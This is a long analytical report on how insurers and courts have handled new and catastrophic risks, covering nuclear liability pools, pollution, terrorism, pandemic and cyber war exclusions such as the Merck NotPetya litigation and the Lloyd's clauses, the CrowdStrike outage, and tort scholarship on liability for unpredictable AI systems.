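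The replacement cover has grown. In 2020 the pool now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) provided $450 million per site, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress prepared for the NRC (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). If an accident cost more, the operators of all 94 reactors would have to contribute up to $137.6 million per reactor, bringing the total cover to about $13.4 billion.

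Butler described the original pricing as "flying by the seat of your pants". The pools looked at what insurers charged for suspension bridges and ocean liners, and at what banks charged for promising a loan that the customer might never need. They set prices according to a reactor's type, use, power, location and containment. Annual quotes for $60 million of cover ranged from $30,500 to $364,000.

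ANI still uses these factors, and also gives credits or adds charges for a reactor's operating record. Its engineers inspect plants to inform pricing and recommend ways to reduce risk, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. ANI shares its inspection reports with policyholders, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which proposes a similar system for AI developers. A well-run plant can thus pay less than a badly run one of the same kind. But size and location usually affect the premium most, and an operator can do little about either once it has built the plant.

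Operators also have a financial interest in one another's safety, because their premium refunds depend on the whole industry's losses. About three-quarters of each premium goes into a reserve for claims, and ANI returns part of it after ten years. Arceneaux and colleagues report refunds of about 62% of the reserve premiums paid between 1957 and 2008. Much of their insurance chapter came from ANI, which has reason to present the system as a success.

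### Pollution

In 1966 insurers widened the standard American liability policy from accidents to "occurrences". A company whose factory had leaked chemicals for years could then claim if it had neither expected nor intended the damage. Large oil spills followed off Cornwall in 1967 and Santa Barbara, California, in 1969. In 1970 insurers excluded damage from pollutants released into land, air or water, unless the release was "sudden and accidental".

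Insurers later argued that "sudden" meant abrupt and that the policy therefore did not cover years of seepage. Policyholders replied that the word can also mean unexpected, so the policy covered a slow leak that nobody knew about. The dispute became far more expensive after 1980, when Congress passed the Superfund law. The law made companies pay to clean up old waste sites without proof of fault, even if the dumping had been legal at the time.

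State supreme courts disagreed about whether "sudden", in the pollution exclusion's exception for "sudden and accidental" releases, meant quick or only unexpected. In *Claussen v. Aetna* (1989), Georgia's court found both meanings reasonable and chose "unexpected", which favoured the policyholder. In *Upjohn v. New Hampshire Insurance* (1991), Michigan's court held that a sudden release must also be quick. Michigan's reading fits the wording better, because "accidental" already means unexpected and Georgia's reading makes "sudden" almost redundant.

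In *Morton International v. General Accident* (1993), New Jersey's court instead considered how insurers had won approval for the exclusion. It found that the industry had told state regulators that the 1970 wording only clarified existing cover, although it greatly reduced that cover. The court therefore refused to let insurers enforce the wording literally, and applied the exclusion only to policyholders that had intentionally discharged a known pollutant.

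In the mid-1980s, insurers replaced their pollution exclusion with one that dropped the exception for sudden and accidental releases and defined pollutants as almost any irritant or contaminant. Lawyers call it the absolute pollution exclusion, although the standard version has exceptions. Courts then had to decide how broadly to apply it. In *American States v. Koloms* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to apply it to carbon monoxide from a building's faulty furnace, because it read the exclusion as covering only traditional environmental pollution. Hawai‘i's Supreme Court, by contrast, applied a pollution exclusion to greenhouse gases in the *Aloha* case.

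Specialist environmental policies restored part of the lost cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews studies of how these policies affect safety. The insurance sometimes seems to make companies less careful about frequent, minor pollution, but it appears to reduce harm from catastrophic risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

Insurers wrote the first pollution exclusion in 1970 because they could foresee pollution claims. They did not foresee how courts would interpret it, or that Congress would create liability for waste already in the ground. They introduced the absolute exclusion after the scale of the clean-up and the weakness of the old wording had become clear.

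### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Trout notes that American insurers had not changed this after earlier attacks, in the United States and elsewhere, that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. One of the earlier attacks was the 1993 truck bombing in the World Trade Center's underground car park.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $80 billion of damage, of which $32.5 billion was insured, more than insurers had lost in any previous event. Claims were made under property, aviation, life and workers' compensation policies at the same time. Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

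The standard terrorism exclusion that most state regulators approved for commercial property generally applied only if an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage in total, or involved nuclear, biological or chemical materials. Insurers were still willing to cover a small bombing, which was no easier to predict than a large one, so they were excluding losses because they were correlated, not because they were unpredictable.

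The withdrawal of terrorism cover froze construction projects and grounded aircraft, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which cancelled the new exclusions and required insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as for other losses. In return, the government agreed to pay 90% of insured losses above each insurer's deductible, within an annual limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. If a policyholder declined the cover, the insurer could exclude terrorism again.

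ANI also relies on this backstop for its nuclear policies. The policies contain no terrorism exclusion, but Arceneaux and colleagues report that without federal support ANI would probably limit terrorism cover to a single amount shared by all its policyholders. It did so between the attacks and the 2002 act.

### Viruses

Business-interruption insurance pays for income lost when a covered event stops a company from operating. In American policies that event is usually "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, insurers worried that a business closed by disease might argue that a virus had damaged its premises.

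In 2006 the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced a standard endorsement that excluded from commercial property policies any loss caused by a virus, bacterium or other microorganism capable of causing illness. ISO told state regulators that property policies had never been meant to cover such losses, and mentioned the possibility of a pandemic. The insurance industry had thus considered the risk of a pandemic 14 years before COVID-19 closed businesses around the world.

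Policyholders with a virus exclusion usually lost their COVID-19 claims. In *Mudpie v. Travelers* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by a San Francisco children's shop, both because of the exclusion and because the shop had suffered no physical loss or damage.

Businesses whose policies lacked the exclusion had a better argument, and some won early rulings. In *Studio 417 v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2020), a federal judge in Missouri let hair salons and restaurants proceed on the theory that virus particles had attached to their property. But in July 2021 the Eighth Circuit ruled for the same insurer in *Oral Surgeons v. Cincinnati Insurance*, holding that the loss of use of a building is not covered without some physical alteration, contamination or destruction. Most American appeals courts ruled similarly, so the basic coverage wording protected many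 insurers that had never added the exclusion.

English policyholders did much better because many of their policies covered disease without requiring physical damage. A typical clause applied if a notifiable disease, one that doctors must report to the authorities, occurred within 25 miles of the premises. Insurers argued that the government would have imposed a national lockdown even without the local cases, so those cases had not caused the loss. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that every case in the country was an equally effective cause of the restrictions and that a policyholder needed only one case within the stated distance.

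No general replacement for the excluded cover emerged in the United States. A 2020 bill to create a federal pandemic backstop, modelled on the one for terrorism, did not pass.

### Recognising a risk and pricing it

Trout argues from several of these episodes that insurers price "known unknowns" (risks they recognise but cannot measure precisely) fairly well, but fail badly on "unknown unknowns" (risks they have never considered). He puts nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths in the first group, and the September 2001 attacks and pandemic business interruption in the second. He says governments and markets did not foresee the second group either.

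Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that would benefit if people were confident that insurers can price new risks. According to the article, the company did not fund the research.

Trout's main measure is the loss ratio, claims divided by premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%. Trout treats a ratio above 90% as a sign that prices were too low or claims unexpectedly high, and one below 40% as a sign of possible overpricing. He gives ratios only for cyber insurance, and his evidence on the other risks is less direct. Life insurers, which model epidemics and in some countries must hold capital against them, came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers suffered heavy losses. Nuclear insurance has been profitable, and insurers did not price terrorism separately before 2001.

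He also cites a 1981 study that calculated the risk of nuclear accidents implied by insurance premiums. It found that insurers were charging as if a reactor core would be damaged about once in every 400 years of operation. In 1975 the government had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

This result is impressive, but it may partly reflect how the pools set prices. Butler says the pools wanted a minimum payment for putting money at risk, however remote the danger, and charged power reactors at least $1,000 per million dollars of cover. A premium set partly this way can imply a high accident rate that no underwriter ever estimated. The profits are also weak evidence, because no American reactor has yet had the catastrophe that the pool exists to cover.

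Insurers recognised the nuclear risk but were not willing to bear all of it. They offered cover up to a fixed limit, the government covered losses above it, and the law capped liability. Adjusted for inflation, the insurers' limit fell from $546 million per site in 1957 to $450 million in 2019. But the pool's members kept 66% of the risk themselves in 2019, up from 31% in 1998, which Trout takes as a sign of growing confidence.

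Pollution, which is not among Trout's case studies, fits neither category well. Insurers recognised the risk in 1970 and still suffered large losses, because their exclusion was disputed and the law changed after they had collected the premiums. He does accept elsewhere in the article that insurers struggle with harm that appears decades after its cause, as asbestos disease did, and that they need a reasonably stable legal system to set prices.

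In the other two cases, whether the risk was known depends on how broadly one describes it. By 2001 insurers knew that terrorists attacked office buildings, and Britain had set up a reinsurance pool for terrorism in 1993 after bombings in London. But American insurers had not considered an attack on the scale of September 2001. ISO named viruses in 2006, but hardly anyone expected governments to close so many businesses for so long. Trout can call these events unknown only by describing them narrowly, as a seller does when seeking an excuse for breach.

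ISO's exclusion also suggests that insurers may decline to cover a risk they recognise. Insurers could price at least some pandemic losses. The organisers of the Wimbledon tennis championships had bought cancellation insurance that covered pandemics, and they collected on it when they cancelled the 2020 tournament.

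## Cyber losses and the war exclusion, 2003 to 2024

For years many property, marine and liability policies did not mention hacking or software failure, so the insurer had to pay if a computer fault led to a loss that the policy covered. Underwriters call this silent cyber. Over two decades they closed most of these gaps and moved the risk into separate cyber policies. The first such policy at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where investors' syndicates insure specialist risks, dates from 1999 (Lloyd's, *Cyber Underwriting*, 2022).

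### Exclusions for hackers and for data

Marine insurers adopted an early cyber exclusion, the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause* (2003), known as CL 380. It removes cover for losses arising from the use of a computer, program or virus "as a means for inflicting harm", so it applies only when someone intends harm. The clause applies if a hacker steers a ship onto rocks, but leaves the ordinary marine cover unaffected if faulty navigation software does so.

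In 2018, speakers at a London conference said that Lloyd's and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, wanted to extend CL 380 to non-malicious incidents (Insurance Marine News, *Marine cyber threat causing problems for t's & c's*, 2018). But the Lloyd's Market Association's *Marine Cargo Cyber Exclusion with Physical Theft Confirmation Endorsement* (2025) still uses the old test, with the same phrase as in 2003.

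American liability insurers instead excluded types of loss. The standard commercial general liability (CGL) policy already excluded damages for lost, corrupted or inaccessible electronic data, according to United Policyholders' *Guidance for businesses on buying cyber liability insurance*. But another part of the policy covered claims that the policyholder had published material that violated someone's privacy, and a company that had lost customer records to hackers could try to claim under it. In 2013 the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced an optional endorsement that removed this cover. In May 2014 it added exclusions for the access or disclosure of confidential information, according to its account in Insurance Journal's *ISO Comments on CGL Endorsements for Data Breach Liability Exclusions* (2014).

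One of the 2014 forms has a limited exception for bodily injury. If software corrupted a hospital's dosage data and a patient was injured as a result, the hospital might still have cover for the patient's claim.

Insurers took a risk when they relied on older wording to exclude cyber losses. In *Tektrol v International Insurance* (2005), a virus had destroyed a company's software. The company's policy excluded damage by malicious persons, in a clause that also listed rioters and locked-out workers. Lord Justice Buxton, in the English Court of Appeal, accepted that the virus's author was a malicious person but read the exclusion as covering only interference directed at the computers on the policyholder's premises. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes him as saying that an insurer wanting to exclude all damage by hackers needed a separate clause.

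### NotPetya and Merck's property insurance

The largest dispute over old wording came from a cyberattack called NotPetya. The attackers broke into the systems of a Ukrainian company that made M.E. Doc, a program businesses used to send tax data to the Ukrainian government, and hid a backdoor in the program's updates. A server in the Ukrainian office of Merck, an American pharmaceutical company, installed the updates automatically.

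On 27 June 2017 the malware spread from there through Merck's global network, infecting about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds, 20,000 in five minutes and eventually more than 40,000. It encrypted their data and displayed a ransom demand, although The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* notes that the encryption was not designed to be reversed. The attack reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft.

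Merck estimated its damage at more than $1.4 billion (Dyson 2022, for S&P Global). It claimed under 26 "all risks" property policies, which covered physical loss or damage from any cause they did not exclude. Together the policies provided $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. They defined physical damage to include the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data and software. The insurers had therefore expressly agreed to cover damaged data, so Merck's cover was not silent in the strict sense. The policies were silent about cyberattacks only in their war exclusion.

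That exclusion applied to loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers' consultants concluded with high confidence that people acting for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. Merck and its insurers disputed who was responsible, but the courts decided the case without resolving that question.

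Judge Thomas Walsh ruled for Merck in December 2021, in an opinion made public the following month. He wrote that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything "remotely close" to these facts. Insurers had used almost the same wording for many years, although both sides knew that cyberattacks, including those by states, had become more common. Because the insurers "did nothing to change the language", Merck could expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare.

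Walsh counted foreseeability against the insurers without asking whether Merck could have foreseen the attack. The insurers had seen such attacks multiply and could have rewritten their policies. They had a model in CL 380, which had excluded malicious uses of computers since 2003. A group of insurance law professors made a similar point on appeal.

The Superior Court of New Jersey's Appellate Division upheld the ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), but gave different reasons. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit the attack but argued that "hostile" covered any government action reflecting ill will or a desire to harm. The judges read the exclusion narrowly and held that it required military action. An attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software did not qualify, no matter who launched it. The judges declined to say which cyberattacks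 might qualify.

The judges also reviewed earlier cases on war exclusions. The insurers relied on *Diamond Shamrock* (1992), in which a war exclusion defeated a manufacturer's claim for money it had paid to Vietnam veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange. That exclusion had not mentioned herbicides, just as Merck's did not mention malware. But the herbicide's only purpose was to wage war, and the people it injured were fighting in that war. In a 1970 case, an exclusion applied to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down when a military flare drifted onto it. By contrast, a 1922 decision treated a collision between two ships as an ordinary accident because bad navigation had caused it, although the war was the reason they were sailing in convoy.

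The Appellate Division's view that NotPetya resembled the collision more than the flare is debatable. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a law firm's critique of the trial ruling, argues that Walsh imported an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare into the exclusion and ignored the word "hostile". The exclusion applied in peacetime, and to a government's agents as well as its forces. If the White House was right, a military had attacked a country with which it was in conflict. One of the cases the judges cited had treated the sinking of the *Lusitania*, a passenger liner, as an act of war, so a civilian target does not by itself rule out the exclusion.

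The result is easier to defend on the burden of proof. An insurer must show that an exclusion clearly applies to the loss, and wording from the 1950s does not clearly apply to malware that arrived in a tax program. The court in *Diamond Shamrock* explained that insurers exclude war because its risks are impossible to evaluate. The risks of a state's cyberattack could also be impossible to evaluate, but Merck's insurers had not written that reason into their policies.

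By the time of the appeal, many of the insurers had settled, leaving eight insurers and about $699 million in dispute. Those eight took the case to the Supreme Court of New Jersey but settled confidentially in January 2024, just before oral argument, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reported. The court then dismissed the appeals without ruling on the exclusion, so the Appellate Division's decision still stands.

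Mondelez, which makes Oreo biscuits, had a similar dispute with Zurich American Insurance. Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya and claimed $100 million under a property policy that covered damage to data from malicious code. Zurich promised an interim payment of $10 million, according to The Irish Times' *Mondelez sues Zurich over $100m cyberhack insurance claim*, but later refused to pay, citing its war exclusion.

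The exclusion (reproduced in Masters 2022) was broader than Merck's in one respect. It applied to loss caused "directly or indirectly" by hostile or warlike action, regardless of any other contributing cause. That might have helped Zurich if Mondelez had blamed the software supplier's poor security, but it did not make "hostile or warlike" any clearer. The companies settled on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to close (Wood 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*), so the case produced no ruling on the exclusion.

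### Lloyd's rewrites the war exclusion

Lloyd's began to eliminate silent cover while these cases were pending. In 2019 it required every policy either to cover cyber losses explicitly or to exclude them. Underwriters made the change in four stages ending in July 2021, and 97.2% of policies written at Lloyd's had a suitable clause by the end of 2022.

Those clauses did not settle what counted as war. The war exclusion that Lloyd's underwriters used most often dated from 1938, and more than 40 versions were in circulation. On 25 November 2021, eleven days before Walsh's ruling, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the underwriters, published four model exclusions for cyber policies. *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (Davison, 2021) presented them as examples that members could adapt.

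In August 2022 Lloyd's issued a bulletin that set minimum requirements for standalone cyber policies from 31 March 2023. The policies had to exclude war and any state-backed cyberattack that significantly impaired a state's security or ability to function. They also had to make clear whether they covered computers outside the impaired state, and to include a robust method of attributing an attack to a state.

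The association's four model clauses all apply to a "cyber operation", meaning the use of a computer by or for a state to disrupt, manipulate or destroy information in another state. *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* is the strictest, and Nos. 2, 3 and 4 leave progressively more covered.

| Model clause | State cyber operations excluded | State cyber operations still covered |
|---|---|---|
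| LMA 5564 (No. 1) | All | None |
| LMA 5565 (No. 2) | Those in the course of a war, those in retaliation between seven named powers, and those with a "major detrimental impact" on a state | Others, up to special limits; none if the limits are left blank |
| LMA 5566 (No. 3) | As No. 2 | Others, up to the normal policy limits |
| LMA 5567 (No. 4) | As No. 3, but retaliation counts only if at least two of the named powers suffer a major detrimental impact | As No. 3, plus the effects on computers outside a state that suffers a major detrimental impact, unless the war or retaliation exclusion applies |

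The named powers are China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A major detrimental impact must affect the state's security or defence, or its functioning through an essential service such as banking, health care or electricity. Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), a law firm's commentary, criticises the lack of definitions for key terms such as "major detrimental impact". It is unclear whether a day without card payments would qualify.

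Under these clauses, cover for Merck's computers in New Jersey would have depended on the version it had bought. If Russia was responsible, No. 1 would have excluded the loss, and so would No. 3 if the insurer proved that the attack had seriously disrupted Ukraine's essential services. Such disruption is plausible, since Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

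No. 4 would have protected coverage for the New Jersey computers from that argument. But its exception for bystanders does not extend to cyber operations carried out during a war, and Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014. Craig Dunn of the insurance broker Aon told The Record that, under one of the new exclusions, a company's American losses from a Russian attack on wartime Ukraine would stay covered, but the text of No. 4 preserves less coverage than that.

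The clauses also include rules for deciding who was responsible. The insurer must prove that the exclusion applies, and the main evidence is whether the government of the country where the affected computer is located blames another state. Until that government decides, the insurer can rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and does not have to pay. The United States took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. A delay that long could harm a company with thousands of disabled computers almost as much as a refusal to pay.

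The association softened this in January 2023. Its revised *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* requires only that both sides consider the reasonable evidence available, which may include a government's statement. It also drops the rule about retaliation between named powers. Versions of the revised No. 4 were the most commonly used exclusions that spring, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023).

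Lloyd's tightened its rules again in May 2024. Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, sorted the clauses in use into seven types. From July 2024, syndicates had to include a compliant clause in any cyber insurance they wrote. From January 2025, they could no longer use clauses that kept cover for bystanders when a state launched a cyberattack as part of a war, though they could still grant this cover expressly, for example in a separate product. Turk acknowledged that not all systemic risk in cyber insurance comes from states.

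### Loss ratios and the CrowdStrike update

NotPetya did little damage to the standalone cyber insurance market. In the United States, claims on standalone policies came to roughly 35% of premiums in 2017 and 2018, below insurers' usual target. Dyson cites an industry estimate that NotPetya cost insurers more than $3 billion. Much of that cost fell on property policies like Merck's.

Ransomware had a much larger effect. The same ratio rose to about 73% in 2020 and was still about 65% in 2021. Lloyd's describes falling prices in 2018 and 2019, followed by steep increases and a reduction in the risk its underwriters took on in 2021.

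Even the worst of these years stayed below Trout's 90% threshold for underpricing. But the figures are weak evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe. Ransomware gangs mostly attacked companies one or a few at a time, so insurers could raise prices as claims accumulated. Insurers would not have time to do that if a single event hit a large share of policyholders in one day.

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending a faulty update to its Falcon security software. The update used 21 data fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

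Like NotPetya, the fault arrived in an automatic update from a trusted supplier, but nobody had meant to cause harm, so neither a war exclusion nor a clause like CL 380 applied. Cover depended on whether a company's cyber policy insured "system failure", meaning an outage without an attack, as well as security breaches. Merck's 2017 policies, for example, included special cover for computer failures without physical damage, but it required "a malicious act directed at" Merck, so a supplier's mistake would not have qualified.

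Waiting periods also reduced insured losses. Cyber policies typically cover lost income only after an outage has lasted 8 to 12 hours, and many businesses recovered within that time. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion. Parametrix, another modelling company, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion, with only 10% to 20% of it insured. By these estimates, the outage was costly but manageable for insurers, partly because their policies left most of the loss with the affected businesses.

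Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at around $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, alleging that a test on a single computer would have caught the error. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own systems for the slow recovery and said their contract capped CrowdStrike's liability at a few million dollars.

Delta alleged gross negligence, a serious form of carelessness that contractual caps on liability often do not cover. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue its claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, and part of its fraud claim. If the cap holds, Delta will bear almost all of a loss it says its supplier could easily have prevented.

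### From silent cyber to silent AI

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the same pattern in insurers' treatment of AI. Ordinary policies covered AI losses because they did not exclude them, and insurers are now adding exclusions faster than they did for cyber. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that approves an entire defective production run, turning one error into thousands of identical claims. A widely used AI model could spread losses further, because unrelated businesses that rely on it would all receive the same faulty update.

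After the *Merck* rulings, leaving old wording in place is risky for insurers. If an AI exclusion is available and an insurer does not use it, a policyholder can argue that the insurer knew of the risk and chose not to exclude it, as Walsh reasoned about cyberattacks. Merck's policies covered damaged data, however, and the argument is weaker where a policy does not cover the kind of loss claimed.

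Many cyber exclusions depend on an attacker, which makes them less useful as a model for AI. CL 380 applies only when someone uses a computer to inflict harm, and the Lloyd's clauses require a state's involvement. Neither was present when the food wholesaler's AI agent put the wrong label on a sauce. An insurer that wants to avoid such losses has to name the technology in the exclusion, as ISO's 2026 forms for generative AI do. Unlike a test based on impairment of a state, this type of exclusion can remove cover for one mislabelled jar as well as for a failure that affects thousands of companies.

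## Courts and scholars on machines that act unexpectedly, 1996 to 2024

The CrowdStrike update crashed computers because people made a mistake in writing and testing it. A program that learns from data can also cause harm through behavior that nobody wrote. Lawyers began asking in the 1990s who would pay for such harm, and some concluded that nobody might have to under ordinary tort rules.

### The argument that nobody is liable

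Karnow, a San Francisco computer lawyer, made this argument in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), before such systems were in wide use. He imagined Alef, an air traffic control system of thousands of small programs running in aircraft, control towers and weather stations. Aircraft makers, pilots and controllers wrote some of the programs, and Alef generates more as needed. Because collision warnings sound long before a collision is imminent, Alef might learn to discount them and route planes too close to obstacles. It might also attribute a sudden loss of altitude to a fuel problem when the plane had just missed another one.

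Karnow reasoned that people would use Alef because it could handle situations its makers had not planned for. It would therefore need freedom to make its own judgments, some of which would be wrong. Its makers could forbid a particular error once they knew about it, but rules strict enough to prevent every error would make the system useless.

A victim suing for negligence must show that the type of harm was foreseeable. The victim must also establish proximate cause, meaning that the defendant's act is one the law should hold responsible, out of all the acts that contributed to the harm. Karnow thought courts could not single out such an act in Alef's case, because the programs involved change from moment to moment and no single contributor could have prevented the error. He compared Alef's bad judgments to unexpected fog and storms, and concluded that courts should treat the judgments as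 superseding causes, which are later events so unforeseeable that they release anyone who was careless earlier from liability.

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argued that a learning system's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after release, which its designer does not control. If a court treated that experience as a superseding cause of the harm, even a careless designer could escape liability, and the victim might have nobody else to sue. California has since restricted such defences by statute. Scherer proposed a public agency to certify AI systems. Makers of certified systems would face only limited liability, while makers of uncertified ones would be strictly liable.

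Karnow's example supports his conclusion only weakly. If Alef steers two planes into each other, the harm is a mid-air collision, which air traffic control exists to prevent. His point about the number of contributors is stronger, since each of them may have been careful. But that makes fault hard to prove, which is a different problem from foreseeability.

Karnow's remedy also weakens his premise. He proposed a "Turing Registry" that would certify programs and charge their developers a premium, which would be higher for more intelligent programs. The registry would compensate anyone harmed by a certified program, regardless of fault or proximate cause, although it might refuse to pay sites that lacked backups and security controls. Karnow distinguished this from ordinary insurance, in which coverage disputes still depend on proximate cause.

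To set premiums, the registry would have to predict how much harm each type of program was likely to do, and Karnow believed it could. But if a registry can predict such harm, a court can reasonably expect a developer to foresee it, just as courts could expect people to foresee floods once rainfall records existed.

### Replies from negligence law

The student note *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* uses American case law to answer the superseding-cause argument. Courts once applied that defence broadly. In *Watson v. Kentucky* (1910), the court held that a railway that had carelessly spilled gasoline could be liable if a bystander ignited it by carelessly lighting a cigar, but not if he ignited it on purpose. Most courts now ask only whether the later event was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. The note quotes a case in which Judge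 Richard Posner said that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot avoid liability by blaming the tiger.

On this view, a developer that sells a program for its ability to adapt cannot treat the adaptation as an outside event, because unpredictability is a known property of the product, like a tiger's temper. The note gives the example of a driver who swerves towards a self-driving car for fun, causing it to veer into a third vehicle. The maker could not have predicted which way the car would turn, but could have foreseen that some drivers would misbehave around it. If the maker was careless, a jury might divide the fault between it and the driver. In states with joint and several liability, the victim could still collect the full amount from the maker, which would then have to recover the driver's share.

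This reply deals with proximate cause, but the victim still has to prove carelessness. Selling a program that will sometimes make mistakes is not negligent in itself, just as selling a car that will sometimes crash is not. To satisfy Learned Hand's formula, the victim must identify a precaution that was worth its cost. According to the note, juries will probably find one easily, because after an accident an expert can usually suggest a change to the code that would have prevented it.

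That is less convincing for a trained model, whose behaviour may not come from any particular line of code. A developer could argue that the only sure precaution was not to sell the product, even if it made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. According to the note, this argument would probably fail. But it has some force if the victim cannot name a test or a limit on the system that would have prevented the error, and much less if the developer skipped a test that its competitors routinely ran.

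Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) raises a similar difficulty about people who use AI tools. A doctor who relies on software that finds tumours better than any colleague could may know its error rate but be unable to tell which answers are wrong. Overruling the software whenever they disagree would lose much of its benefit, which comes partly from finding what doctors miss. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonable doctor would have done differently, and there may be no good answer. Selbst thought that a society that wanted to keep such tools would probably need a way to compensate victims without proof of fault.

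His argument is harder to answer than Karnow's because he accepts that the harm was foreseeable. It does little to help the food wholesaler whose AI agent mislabelled the curry sauce, since anyone could have compared the new recipe with the old label.

### Strict liability

Strict liability would make much of this debate irrelevant. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) thought existing product liability law could handle most accidents involving driverless cars. For crashes that nobody could explain, he proposed making the companies behind the car strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove a defect.

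Without such a rule, foreseeability can still affect whether a product counts as defective. Many American courts treat a design as defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, argued that both negligence and strict liability would probably be insufficient to hold companies responsible for truly autonomous robots.

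Another route to liability is the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply this rule to training and deploying advanced AI systems, because nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe. By this reasoning, the lack of control that developers cite in their defense strengthens the case for making them pay for any harm a system causes.

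Whether AI is in common usage depends on how a court describes the activity, because only a few companies train the most advanced models but vast numbers of people use them. The rule also requires the danger to be foreseeable, though not exactly how it will cause harm. A court could plausibly apply the rule to an experimental model with dangerous capabilities, but is unlikely to apply it to software that orders food supplies.

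### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

Unexpected behaviour by a program can also produce a contract that one side never wanted. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned trades that computers had made at about 250 times the market rate on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, and that Quoine had then cancelled. Quoine also did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, the constant placing of buy and sell orders that lets others trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that placed its orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade bitcoin for ether. Over the next six days the existing orders ran down.

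By 19 April so few orders were left on Quoine's exchange that its software wrongly calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that based its prices on other orders on the exchange. When there were too few, the program used a price of 10 bitcoin per ether, which B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a contract term that made completed orders irreversible.

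Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of a unilateral mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party did not know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were complete.

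The trial judge therefore considered what Boonen had known when he wrote the program. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected his choices. On appeal, four of the five judges agreed with this approach but also considered what he knew up to the moment of each trade. Otherwise, a trader who later discovered a fault could have left the program running to exploit it. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake.

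The judges found that Boonen had not known of the customers' mistake, since he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect his firm if something unexpected happened, and had already reduced it from 50 bitcoin. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

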